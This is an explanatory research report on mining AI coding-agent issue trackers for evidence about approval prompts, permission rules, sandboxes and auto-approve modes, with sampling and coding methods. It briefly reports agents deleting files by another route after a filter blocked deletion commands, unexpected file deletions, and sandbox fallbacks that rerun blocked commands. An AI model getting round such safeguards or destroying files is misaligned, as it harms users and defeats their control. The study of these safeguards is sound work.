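# Public issue trackers as evidence on user control, autonomy and safety in AI agent frameworks

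## What agent frameworks must decide, and what their trackers record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or running commands, to complete a task. An agent framework is software for building or running agents, either a library that programmers build on or a finished tool. The best-known finished tools are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. These coding agents usually run on the user's computer with the user's privileges, so they can delete or send away nearly anything the user could.

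Developers of an agent framework have to decide when the agent must stop and ask the user, which files and networks it may access, and which protections are on by default. Users often dislike these decisions, and many say so in public. Most of these projects have an issue tracker, a website (usually part of GitHub, the code-hosting service) where anyone can report a fault or request a change and the maintainers can reply. The threads are evidence of how people weigh an agent's independence against the damage it might do, but they are hard to interpret without some knowledge of how the frameworks and trackers work.

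### From a request to a changed file

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how an agent tool handles a request. A user starts Codex in a project folder and asks it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder above the project. The request goes first to the harness, the part of an agent tool that carries out the model's requested actions and applies the safeguards. The harness forwards the request to the language model with a description of the available tools. The model cannot access the disk itself, so it replies with a tool call, a structured message naming a tool and its inputs. The harness checks the call, runs it and sends back the result so that the model can choose its next step. A session may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

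The harness contains the code for some tools, such as those that read, write or search a file. The shell tool instead passes a line of text to the operating system's command interpreter, which can start any program on the machine. Here the model used the shell. It wrote a script that confirms the file exists, makes the substitution and prints the result. Codex displayed the script and asked whether to run it. One option was to approve it and not be asked again about that type of command. After approval, the script changed the file outside the project.

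A safeguard can act at four points along that path. When an agent uses a built-in tool, the harness's own code opens the file, so the harness can identify the exact file and apply a permission rule. A permission rule is a setting that allows a class of actions, denies it, or requires the user's approval. These rules don't control file access through the shell, where other programs read and write the files.

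For shell commands, harnesses therefore check the text of each command against a list of patterns before running it. According to Anthropic's permissions manual for Claude Code, deny rules are checked first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, so a narrow permission cannot create an exception to a broad ban. An instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts, but not the rules the harness enforces. However, many different commands can have the same effect, and according to the manual, a rule against one program "isn't a security boundary around the program". In one Codex issue that Zhong and colleagues summarise, a built-in filter blocked the usual deletion commands even though the user had granted full access, and the agent deleted the files by another route.

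A sandbox avoids the problem of reading commands by limiting what they can reach. The operating system or a container enforces the limit. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox by default gives commands no network access and lets them write only in the current workspace and temporary folders. A few protected places inside the workspace, such as the folder that holds the version history, stay read-only. Whatever lies inside the sandbox's limits remains exposed. The sandbox can also block legitimate work. Another issue in the collection of Zhong and colleagues concerns people who needed the graphics processor for machine learning, could not reach it from inside the Codex sandbox, and switched off every sandbox protection to use it.

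Finally, the approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse an action before it runs. In Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command shows the command and a one-line description. The user can approve it once, approve it and skip the prompt for similar commands, hand later decisions to an automatic check, or refuse. The prompt cannot show the command's effect, which may be hard to work out from the text. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex wrote commands of up to 330 characters for simple single-step tasks. A short command can be just as opaque if it launches a script that the user has not opened.

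A model can answer approval requests in place of a person. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews actions, and Codex can send its approval requests to a reviewer agent. Harnesses also tend to have an auto-approve mode, often called YOLO mode, that runs actions without asking the user. Gemini CLI prompts by default, and users can turn on its YOLO mode only from the command line, according to Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)*.

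### Control, autonomy and safety

Arguments about these safeguards involve three goods that people easily confuse. User control means that the user can see and determine what the agent does. Autonomy means that the agent proceeds without asking. Safety means that no harm results, regardless of who wanted the action. A wiped archive is therefore a safety failure whether the model misread the request or the user ordered the deletion and later regretted it. Zhong and colleagues, who studied 290 public reports of file damage and related flaws, excluded cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, so their idea of misuse covers fewer cases than failures of safety as defined here.

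A sandbox can let an agent ask the user for permission less often without making the agent more dangerous. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that sandboxing lets Codex work unattended because it limits the damage a mistake can do, so there is less reason to interrupt the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes the same case for Claude Code, and Inventive HQ's *How to manage permissions and sandboxing* repeats Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts. That figure comes from Anthropic's own internal use and doesn't show how many of the removed prompts had been worth reading.

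In an outside measurement of approval requests, Zhong and colleagues gave four agents 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation. Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox first, needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini CLI. Codex also completed every task, while Gemini CLI completed 75%, mostly because its rules barred it from files outside the project. The test program accepted every request and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so a real user would probably see more prompts.

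The gain in safety is harder to measure. In a second test of 11 tasks, ordinary-looking commands secretly deleted or overwrote files. Codex's sandbox stopped them, but Codex then offered to rerun them outside the sandbox. Its prompt showed the command but gave no sign of the damage it would do. The researchers scored these runs as "asked user", neither a success nor a failure, which seems right because a sandbox that offers this option protects users only until they approve the rerun.

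User control and safety can conflict. In May 2026 a Gemini CLI user filed *Command substitution block should be user-configurable, not a hardcoded wall* (2026). Command substitution is a shell feature that runs one command inside another and uses its output, and Gemini CLI blocked it with no way to opt out. The user wanted a setting to lift the block, off by default, and wanted YOLO mode either to lift it automatically or to give a warning that the model could act on. The user also complained of waste, because the model writes out a whole command before it is refused. The maintainers have to choose between giving the machine's owner this control and keeping a protection the owner doesn't want.

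Such choices carry real risk. OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux, whose statement Willison (2026) reproduces, said that this happened most commonly with full access on and neither the sandbox nor automatic review running. Safeguards that interrupt users too often can make this risk worse. OpenAI attributes the use of full access partly to its own restrictions, because users grow tired of approving mundane network calls and small scripts and switch to a mode where the sandbox blocks nothing.

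The number of prompts is also a poor measure of control. In *Disable permissions ask in sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Hedi_Ghediri asked for a way to stop Cursor from prompting at all, so that a command that hit the sandbox boundary would just fail and the agent would have to deal with the failure. This user still wanted to decide what the agent could do, but once, in advance. Frequent prompts can also give users little control. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change in its product, and people may be less careful with someone else's test project than with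 their own. Even allowing generously for that, most of the testers were not exercising much control.

Some users do want the agent to ask before it acts. Zhong and colleagues list a Codex issue in which a user complained that OpenAI had deliberately removed a mode that asked before each edit. A Claude Code user proposed a middle option, automatic approval that would expire after a set time, task or number of steps.

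### Six harnesses in spring 2026

Defaults differ widely between products. The table below follows the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, who cite product documentation they retrieved between 27 March and 1 April 2026. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. "Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside. Bubblewrap and Landlock are Linux sandboxing mechanisms, and Docker runs programs in containers.

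| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside the project | Shell filter as shipped | Rules a user can add | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompt before writes | Prompt | About 150 rules (closed code) | Tools: by path and tool. Shell: wildcards | Opt-in (Bubblewrap) |
| Codex CLI | Allowed | Prompt before reads, no writes | 120 rules | Tools: none. Shell: command prefixes | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
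| OpenCode | Allowed | Prompt | 10 rules | Tools: by path and tool. Shell: wildcards | None |
| Gemini CLI | Prompt before writes | Denied | 75 rules | Tools: by tool. Shell: regular expressions | Opt-in (Docker) |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | None | Tools: best-effort blocklist. Shell: wildcards, to allow only | On, with fallback (Landlock) |
| VS Code Copilot | Prompt before writes | Denied | 122 rules | Tools: none. Shell: regular expressions, to allow or deny only | Opt-in (Bubblewrap) |

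Reading one column of the table alone can be misleading. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor all let the agent write anywhere in the project without asking, but only Codex and Cursor back that permission with a sandbox. The number of filter rules doesn't measure strictness either, because a rule can allow a command as well as block it.

Several cells in the table were out of date before the end of the year. By November 2026, Anthropic's page on permission modes listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions, so the prompt before each write now belongs to what the company calls Manual mode. OpenAI's security page names Bubblewrap as the Linux sandbox for Codex, but the table lists Landlock. Vaughan (2026) reported in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* at the end of August that Codex had retired "untrusted", an approval policy under which it asked before running any command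 outside a trusted set. Two complaints about Codex prompts filed six months apart may therefore concern different behaviour, so a reader has to check which version each writer was using.

### The parts of a tracker

An issue is a public report, question or request in a project's tracker. Readers can reply with written comments or attach emoji reactions. People often use the thumbs-up reaction as a vote, so the comment and reaction counts measure different things. A mirror site's copy of the Gemini CLI request about command substitution, issue 27393, shows it as still open, with nine comments, no reactions and one assignee, the person responsible for dealing with it.

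Labels are short tags for sorting issues. This issue has six, including "enhancement", "p3" (apparently a low priority), "bot-triaged" and "possible-duplicate". The "bot-triaged" label means that software did at least some of the sorting, so a count of labels may reflect automated guesses more than considered human judgment.

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers either merge into the project or close unmerged. In April 2026, YumaKakuya (2026) submitted a pull request to OpenCode that would skip approval prompts but keep all of the user's deny rules. YumaKakuya described it as a minimal alternative to a larger pull request and left the choice to the maintainers. Someone who found only this thread, and saw it closed, could easily conclude that the maintainers had rejected the idea when they had only preferred the other version.

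A commit is a saved change to the code with a message attached. The message can name the pull request the commit came from and the issue it resolves, so a researcher can trace a complaint to the exact lines that changed. For example, *Agent IDE*, an independent copy of the Codex code, preserves a commit that stops Codex from automatically approving certain destructive commands in Git, the version-control program. The commit message cites pull request 10258 and describes the change as a fix for issue 10160 "and some more", without identifying the other issues.

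People who close a GitHub issue can record the reason as completed, not planned or duplicate. Many projects also use bots to close inactive threads. Establishing how a thread ended (its disposition) therefore requires reading the comments and links as well as the recorded reason.

Serious security flaws are mostly reported outside the public tracker. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* directs anyone who finds a vulnerability to a private form run through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. The public usually learns of the flaw from a security advisory, which the project publishes once it has a fix. The advisory describes the result, but the discussion that led to it generally stays private.

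### Public trackers, closed code and the people in them

A project can have a public issue tracker while its code stays closed. The GitHub page for Anthropic's *Claude Code* invites users to file issues and holds a set of plugins, but Anthropic keeps the program's source closed. *Is Claude Code Open Source* points out that the licence is a single line reserving all rights, so people may read the page and file issues but may not copy or modify the program. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally shipped a file that exposed some 512,000 lines of the source, but the file covered only one version and had no history of who changed what or why. A researcher can therefore read a complaint about Claude Code and any reply to it, but cannot check the fix in the code and must rely on release notes and manuals.

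A product can be partly open and partly closed. OpenAI wrote in an early introduction to its Codex command-line tool that it was building the tool in the open and welcomed bug reports, feature requests and pull requests. The Codex extension for code editors is closed source. When the extension's approval selector disappeared one week, a user started the thread *Approval mode disappeared from Codex IDE extension*. The user could not tell whether the change was a bug or a decision, and had no source code to check.

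The word "developers" is often ambiguous in reports on these disputes, because the people who use coding agents and the people who make them are mostly programmers. Users run the agent and live with its defaults. Outside contributors such as YumaKakuya write code for the project but cannot decide whether to adopt it. Maintainers can accept changes and close issues, and in a company's project most of them are its employees. For Codex, a template from OpenAI (2025) sets separate requirements for pull requests from outside the company and warns that the project may close those whose writers have not read the rules. A claim that developers want fewer prompts might rest on forum posts from users, a contributor's unmerged code, or a default that the maintainers chose, and these groups can want different things.

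## Choosing projects and collecting the threads

Users, outside contributors and maintainers leave different kinds of threads, so a researcher should choose a question before downloading anything. Studying how maintainers answer requests for fewer approval prompts requires feature requests, unmerged pull requests and the comments on both, while studying how sandboxes fail requires bug reports and the fixes that followed. Neither set can show how often agents misbehave, because trackers don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

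After writing down the question, the researcher chooses projects, sets a snapshot date, picks labels and search terms, saves each thread with its history, and records every exclusion. Most of these steps remove threads, and readers usually can't tell from the final percentages which threads are missing.

Five large studies have already collected threads from agent software, but none was designed to study user control. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin et al., 2026) classified bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati et al., 2026) classified faults in 40 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and, on GitHub, usually its tracker). *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu et al., 2026) examined bugs and feature requests in five developer libraries. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*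 (Asgari, Panichella et al., 2025) examined the difficulties programmers face when building agents. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu, Upadhyay et al., 2026) traced how eight projects for running several agents together have grown and how their maintainers resolve issues.

### Choosing projects

Most of these studies relied on GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that any GitHub user can add to a project with one click. Zhu and colleagues listed 99 candidates, removed those that did not fit their definition of an agent framework, and kept the five with the most stars: AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. Asgari and colleagues began with seven frameworks that came up often on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They added the five most-starred projects under each of two GitHub topic tags, plus one project to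 cover Java and Kotlin. Shah and colleagues used stars only to set a minimum, requiring each project to have more than 1,000 stars and at least 30 issues.

Anyone can repeat a ranking by stars, and it keeps out abandoned experiments and homework. Researchers have worried about such material for over a decade. The literature review *Open Source Software Development Challenges* (2020) lists a 2014 paper by Kalliamvakou and colleagues, *The promises and perils of mining GitHub*, and *Towards Understanding the Open Source Interest in Gender-Related GitHub Projects* (2023) says that personal projects, for example, can bias a collection. The perils seem to matter more in some projects than in others. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) compared six measures of contributors' activity in eight projects, with and without a precaution against one known peril. At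 least four of the six measures changed significantly in four projects, and none did in three.

Stars are a poor guide to how much people argue, though. Asgari and colleagues report about 62,000 stars and 888 issues for MetaGPT, but 27,000 stars and 4,806 issues for Semantic Kernel.

A bigger problem for a study of control is that star rankings of "agent frameworks" mostly list libraries. The programmer who builds on a library usually decides when the agent must ask, so disputes about approval prompts are more likely to appear in that programmer's own project. Zhu and colleagues excluded end-user applications, which rules out coding agents. Shah and colleagues kept only Python repositories, which rules out Codex and Gemini CLI, which are written mainly in Rust and TypeScript. Both choices make sense for studying faults in libraries, but they would remove some of the most useful trackers for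 this report.

I would not use stars as more than a low floor.

A better plan is to list the projects whose harness has an approval prompt, permission rules or a sandbox, and pick ones that differ in their defaults and in who runs them. Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Claude Code would make a reasonable first set, since their defaults differed widely in spring 2026. Because the projects are chosen by judgment, the results don't generalise to agent software as a whole, and critics may suspect the researcher of picking trackers that suit an argument. Publishing the selection rule before reading any threads partly addresses that suspicion.

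The rule for choosing projects also needs testing. When two annotators working with Shah and colleagues first sorted candidate repositories into agent projects and others, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.83 after they refined the criteria.

One large project can also dominate the data. LangChain supplied 57% of the 15,822 issues that Zhu and colleagues collected, so a percentage for the whole collection mostly describes LangChain. Reporting each project separately avoids this. Some disputes never reach GitHub. For example, the request for a Cursor sandbox without prompts appeared on Cursor's own forum.

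### Fixing a date and saving the threads

A tracker changes daily, so a study needs a cut-off date. Zhang and colleagues collected issues closed by 12 December 2025, and Asgari and colleagues ran all their queries on 28 December 2025.

A fixed date also lets other people check the download. Asgari and colleagues counted 8,927 LangChain issues, and Zhu and colleagues, whose collection runs to March 2026, counted 9,019, a plausible difference for three months. Liu and colleagues have only 558 closed issues for LangChain, although nearly all of the project's issues were closed by the end of 2025. Their totals for AutoGen and LlamaIndex are exactly 750 and 800, while Asgari and colleagues counted 2,910 and 6,833. These round totals suggest that some downloads stopped early, so comparisons between projects in that study deserve caution.

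GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query, and its standard interface for listing issues also returns pull requests, so a careless script can undercount or overcount issues without producing an error. *More Effective Software Repository Mining* (2020) warns that incorrect use of GitHub's interface may bias results.

An issue filed two days before the snapshot will probably still be open, whatever the maintainers think of it. In Asgari and colleagues' collection, closed issues took a median of 9 days to close, while open issues had a median age of 219 days. Excluding threads younger than about 90 days would give maintainers time to answer most of the issues they were going to answer quickly.

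The researcher should save each thread's GitHub timeline along with its current text, because users rewrite their first posts, maintainers change titles and labels, and a bot may close an issue that a person later reopens. The timeline records most of these events, including which account closed the thread. Without it, an issue that a bot closed for inactivity can look the same as one that a maintainer refused. The researcher should also save the stated closing reason, any linked pull requests and the product version the user reported. GitHub Archive, an outside service that *Towards Understanding the Open Source Interest in Gender-Related GitHub Projects* lists among the available tools, stores public activity every hour, so it may preserve a post that its writer later changed or deleted.

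According to *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025), GitHub's acceptable use policy allows research only on public, non-personal information, and publishing the identities of the contributors whose pull requests fail most often would be unethical. A researcher can replace each username with a code and a role, such as user or maintainer, and still trace who decided what. Exact quotations can still reveal who wrote them, because readers can look them up with a search engine.

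### Labels, search terms and exclusions

Most teams can't read a tracker with 10,000 issues in full, so researchers first select a subset. The five studies did this in quite different ways.

| Study | Projects | Threads at the start | Threads kept | What the design leaves out | Closest result on safety or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 coding agents | 26,675 issues | 3,864 | Open issues, feature requests, user misuse | 1.7% security bugs |
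| Zhu and colleagues | 5 libraries | 15,822 issues | 6,478 | Issues without a bug or feature label, theoretical security reports | 3.1% of feature requests concern reliability and security |
| Asgari and colleagues | 18 repositories | 67,193 issues | 64,098, of which 382 hand-coded | Empty, one-word and non-English issues | 8.9% "policy and template" friction |
| Shah and colleagues | 40 repositories | 24,193 closed issues and merged changes | 13,602, of which 385 hand-coded | Open issues, feature requests, unmerged changes | No category for approvals or security |
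| Liu and colleagues | 8 multi-agent systems | 10,813 closed issues | 4,731 | Open issues, issues without a linked pull request | No safety category among the labels |

Filtering issues by label takes the least effort and can account for nearly all exclusions. Zhu and colleagues kept only issues labelled as bugs or feature requests, which removed 9,211 issues before any were read. Reading the remaining 6,611 removed 133 more. They acknowledge that inconsistent labelling may have excluded relevant issues. They also dropped "theoretical security advisories", meaning reports of a weakness without an observed failure. Such reports would belong in a study of safeguards, since they include cases where a user notices a hole in a permission rule before losing any files.

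Liu and colleagues kept closed issues only if they had a linked pull request, which reduced SuperAGI's issues from 274 to 4. Maintainers who decline a request seldom need to change any code, so this rule removes most refusals. The number of issues kept also depends on how carefully each project links issues to pull requests.

Shah and colleagues searched for fault-related keywords, then removed items that were not in English or were unrelated to Python files or documentation, which left 19,947. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to cut these to 13,602. On 68 hand-labelled items, the model was right 83% of the time and caught 97% of the real bugs. This accuracy is good enough to save a lot of reading, but the discarded items included feature requests and user mistakes, where many arguments about control would be.

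The resulting taxonomy has 34 types of fault, none of them for approval prompts. When the same researchers surveyed 145 practitioners about it, one described workflows that got stuck waiting for a human to approve the next step. The researchers concluded that approval checkpoints may need a more explicit place in the taxonomy. So approval failures did occur in practice, but the filters, the small sample or the categories had hidden them.

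Reliability and security motivated about 25 of the 809 feature requests that Zhu and colleagues studied. The largest group, at 18.5%, wanted more flexible ways to organise agents and tasks. This flexibility gives control to the programmer who designs the workflow, so these requests are weak evidence of what the person running an agent wants to approve.

Asgari and colleagues sorted issues into 13 topics using a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. One topic, "Policy & Template Enforcement Friction", supposedly covers guardrails, validation and compliance. It contains 5,713 issues, 8.9% of the total, and 44.9% of them were still open, compared with 12.5% overall. The high share of open issues may not reflect a backlog of disputes over safeguards. Several thousand of the topic's issues come from tools for searching documents, and one of these tools, RAGFlow,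 had nearly half of its 6,186 issues open. Boilerplate can also produce a topic by itself if a project's issue form puts the same sentences about policies and templates into every report. Reading a few dozen of the threads would show whether they are about safeguards.

Whatever filter researchers use, they should list each discarded thread by number, with the reason for dropping it. A count alone is less useful because readers can't use it to find and read a sample of those threads.

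### What a filter for closed bugs removes

Of the five studies, the one by Zhang and colleagues is closest to the subject of this report because it covers coding agents. The researchers downloaded closed issues with a bug label because they expected these to contain enough discussion to confirm a defect. They then inspected each issue by hand.

| Tool | All issues | Closed bugs | Bugs studied | Share of all issues studied |
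|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 | 15.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 | 4.1% |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 | 30.7% |
| Total | 26,675 | 6,051 | 3,864 | 14.5% |

The first filter removed 20,624 issues, or 77% of the total. It removed 92% of Gemini CLI's issues, compared with 51% of Codex's. Gemini CLI may have had fewer bugs, but its maintainers may also have labelled fewer of them or closed them more slowly. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

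Hand inspection removed another 2,187 threads. Some were duplicates, some concerned features the developers had since abandoned, and others came from "user misuse or configuration errors". A complaint from someone whose agent deleted files in YOLO mode could easily fall into that last group, depending on who was judging. Dropping duplicates is sensible for counting distinct bugs, but it reduces thirty people's complaints about the same prompt to one.

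When users complain about a default, the software is usually working as its makers intended. Maintainers therefore tend to label the complaint as an enhancement, leave it open while people argue, or close it as expected behaviour. This filter would have excluded the Gemini CLI request to make the command substitution block configurable for two reasons, since the request was labelled "enhancement" and was still open. If only 2% of the 20,624 issues removed at the first step concerned approvals or sandboxes, the filter would have removed about 410 relevant threads, about six times the 66 security bugs in the final collection.

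Zhang and colleagues traced 160 of the remaining bugs (4.1%) to permissions and security. In 133 of these, the agent lacked a privilege it needed or a platform's security restrictions blocked it. When classified by symptom, 41 bugs involved actions that happened silently or without authorisation. Closed bug reports about permissions therefore concern blocked work far more often than missing protection. This fits the researchers' suspicion that people mostly report failures that stop them working, a bias that needs separate treatment.

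For a question about defaults, it is safer to download every issue, open or closed and regardless of label, along with merged and unmerged pull requests, and then filter by subject.

### How many threads to read

Asgari and colleagues read 382 of their 64,098 issues by hand. The number comes from a standard formula:

$$n_0 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}, \qquad n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N}$$

Here *p* is the share of threads in some category, *e* is the acceptable error, *N* is the number of threads in the collection, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Researchers who don't know *p* assume 50%, which gives the largest error. With an error of 5 percentage points, the first formula gives a sample of 384 threads, and the correction for a finite collection reduces this to 382. Shah and colleagues calculated their 385 in much the same way.

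A random sample of 382 threads works well for common categories. If half the tracker concerns installation problems, the sample will usually put the figure between 45% and 55%. A topic that makes up 2% of the tracker would appear in about eight sampled threads, though chance could put the count anywhere from three to thirteen. Two per cent is realistic, given the 1.7% figure for security bugs in coding agents.

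Eight threads are enough to show that the topic is rare, but too few to show what usually happens in threads about it. If maintainers declined four of the eight requests, for example, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The full collection would contain roughly 1,280 threads on the topic. To measure the refusal rate to within 5 percentage points, a researcher would need about 300 of them, and would have to read some 15,000 random threads to find that many.

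A researcher can save time by searching for keywords such as "approval", "sandbox", "permission" and "YOLO", and reading only the matches. This can produce hundreds of relevant threads in an afternoon, but the matches don't show how common the topic is. The 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied have the same limitation. They can show how agents destroy files, but not what share of all reports involve file damage. Keyword searches also return irrelevant threads, since "permission denied" is an ordinary operating system error message, and they miss users who describe the problem in other words, such as "keeps nagging me".

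A researcher can check for missed threads by reading a random sample of the non-matching ones. But even if none of 300 sampled threads is relevant, up to about 1% of the rest could be. In a collection this size, that could mean more than 600 missed threads.

Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups and draws from each, usually in proportion to its size, which doesn't help with rare topics. Shah and colleagues sampled frameworks, libraries, tools and applications this way, so groups that were small in the collection were also small in the sample. Asgari and colleagues used Neyman allocation, which takes more threads from groups that are large or internally varied. Their 13 topics were about equally varied, so the result was close to proportional. The policy topic made up 8.9% of the issues and 9.2% of the sample. Within each topic, they also favoured issues that the topic model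 had assigned with high confidence. This gives clearer examples but under-represents borderline threads, and it means the simple 5-point margin no longer strictly applies.

To study a rare topic, the researcher has to sample far more threads about it than its share of the total. Suppose a keyword search finds 1,280 threads about approvals and sandboxes. The researcher reads 150 of these and 232 of the other 62,800 or so, instead of 382 drawn at random from the whole set. The refusal rate within the group then has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, while the margin for common categories in the rest grows from 5 points to a little over 6.

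Estimates for the whole tracker then need weights, because each of the 150 threads represents about 9 threads in the collection and each of the 232 represents about 270. If one of those 232 is a complaint about approval prompts that the keywords missed, it adds about 270 threads to the estimate for that topic. The choice of search terms therefore still matters a good deal, and it is worth reading a small random batch of threads first to learn which terms users use for these topics.

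## Classifying threads and checking the labels

To use a saved thread as evidence about a tradeoff, researchers record what each person wanted and what they would give up for it. They do this with a coding sheet, a fixed list of questions that two people can answer separately before comparing their answers. The sheet below has six fields. The first four apply to each comment, because people in the same thread often want different things, and the last two apply to the whole thread.

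| Field | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | User, outside contributor, maintainer, bot, unclear | Go by GitHub's role tag, not by tone |
| Safeguard at stake | Approval prompt, permission rule, command filter, sandbox, auto-approve mode, automatic reviewer | Pick the one the speaker wants to change or keep |
| Good wanted | User control, autonomy, safety, none stated | At most two, each with a phrase to back it up |
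| Cost named | Interruption, wasted time or tokens, blocked work, damage or leaked data, upkeep, none stated | Only costs the speaker mentions |
| Disposition | Fixed, merged, declined with a reason, duplicate, closed for inactivity, left open | Judge from the comments, and note GitHub's own status beside it |
| Reason given | By design, possible another way, out of scope, breaks existing setups, not worth the upkeep, cannot reproduce, other, none | Only a maintainer's words count |

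Most mistakes come from filling in what a speaker left out. Someone who asks for fewer prompts probably finds them annoying, but if the post doesn't mention interruptions, the cost is "none stated". Someone who objects to a safeguard may still care about safety, which is easy to miss. The user who filed *Command substitution block should be user-configurable, not a hardcoded wall* wanted Gemini CLI to keep its block as the default for everyone else. That issue should be coded as user control and autonomy, with wasted tokens as the cost.

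### One thread, comment by comment

Aider is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. In April 2025, DhivakarK-git proposed *Make confirm_ask behavior consistent with explicit confirmation handling*, a change to the code that asks users for confirmation. Aider's auto-approve setting answers yes to most questions, but a few, such as whether to run a shell command, need an explicit yes from the user. With auto-approve on, Aider skipped those questions and acted as if the user had refused, so the commands didn't run. The contributor wanted Aider to ask those questions even with auto-approve on.

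The safeguard at stake is the same throughout, an approval prompt under auto-approve mode, so the table omits that field.

| Comment | Speaker | Good wanted | Cost named | Coder's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposes the change | Outside contributor | User control | None stated | Worries that users lose a confirmation step by accident |
| 2. Asks if this fixes a bug, and for a test that shows it | Maintainer | None stated | None stated | Routine request, not resistance |
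| 3. Describes the current behaviour and adds tests | Outside contributor | User control, safety | Blocked work | Wants a deliberate decision before critical commands run |
| 4. Replies that Aider is meant to refuse here | Maintainer | Autonomy | None stated | Reason: by design, since these users often aren't supervising |
| 5. Suggests an optional setting, agrees to close the request | Outside contributor | User control | None stated | Nobody answers the suggestion |

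The third comment is the hardest to code. The contributor appeals to safety, but Aider already refused to run the risky commands in this mode. The change would have let some of them run after the user approved, which would have increased user control and, if anything, slightly reduced safety. The sheet should record the good that the speaker names, with a separate note on what the change would do.

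A hasty coder could also misread the fourth comment. The maintainer's reason is about autonomy, since it concerns people who want the agent to work alone. But the maintainer is defending a refusal. The agent doesn't interrupt these users, but it also doesn't run the riskiest commands, and the users can't approve them. A prompt would presumably leave an unattended session waiting for an answer, but the maintainer doesn't mention that drawback, so the coder shouldn't record it.

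The pull request is still open in a mirror site's copy, but its disposition is "declined with a reason" because the maintainer rejected the idea and the contributor accepted the answer. Counting by GitHub's status field would put it under pending. The thread contains no decision on the optional setting, which is a different proposal.

### Reasons for saying no

Many reports filed as bugs turn out to be something else. *ISSUELIGHTER* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of such reports. In 2011 Sun examined more than 600 invalid bug reports and found mainly testing errors, misunderstandings of what the software should do, and faults in outside libraries. Panichella and colleagues found in 2021 that maintainers mostly used the label "wontfix" for feature requests they thought unnecessary and for mistaken bug reports. More recently, Huang and colleagues found that 41.7%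 of reports on deep learning compilers were false alarms. None of these studies concerned agents, but they are a good reason not to treat a project's bug label as proof of a bug.

Ran and colleagues studied issues from pandas, scikit-learn and mypy, three tools for Python programmers. They found the projects' labels too inconsistent to rely on, and some issues had no label, so they read 520 issues and assigned the types themselves. They called an issue valid if the maintainers had acknowledged its core claim. They classed 257 as invalid and sorted these into 13 causes, several of which appear in shortened form in the coding sheet above.

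The largest cause, with 97 of the 257, was "user misunderstanding", which includes cases where the software did what its makers intended. That category works for a data library, but in disputes over safeguards it combines users who didn't know the agent was supposed to refuse with users who knew and think it shouldn't. The Aider contributor was in the first group at the start of the thread and roughly in the second by the end, when they asked for an optional setting. The coding sheet uses "by design" for the maintainer's reason in both cases, so a coder should note separately whether the user understood the design.

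Reading threads by hand is slow. To determine only whether maintainers accepted a report, a decent shortcut is to count an issue as valid if it led to a merged pull request. When Ran and colleagues tested this rule, it disagreed with their hand labels in only 11 of the 520 cases. They had chosen projects whose maintainers document their decisions well, so the rule may do worse elsewhere. It also can't show why maintainers accepted or rejected a report.

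Maintainers' reasons for closing a report can also change, so each coded reason needs a date. In four cases, the researchers' own software agent found facts that nobody had raised before the maintainers closed the report as invalid. The researchers filed new reports with this evidence, and the maintainers accepted all four and merged fixes.

### What people say and what projects choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what people choose when they have to give something up). Issue trackers contain both, and the two can conflict within a single project.

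OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can act through files, a browser and messaging accounts. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an optional "auto" mode for commands on that machine. The mode works much like the automatic review in Codex and refers doubtful commands to the user. The developers write that running with no prompts is "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". They say they are not changing the default, which, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, is to run commands without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings.

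A coder could accurately record the announcement as favouring more review and the default as favouring autonomy, so the sheet should keep the two records separate. The developers explain the difference by saying that they are still testing the new mode and don't want to take away the operator's choice. They may also have feared that existing automated jobs would stall at a prompt, but this is a guess that the default can't confirm, because a project's choice of default doesn't show which of its constraints mattered.

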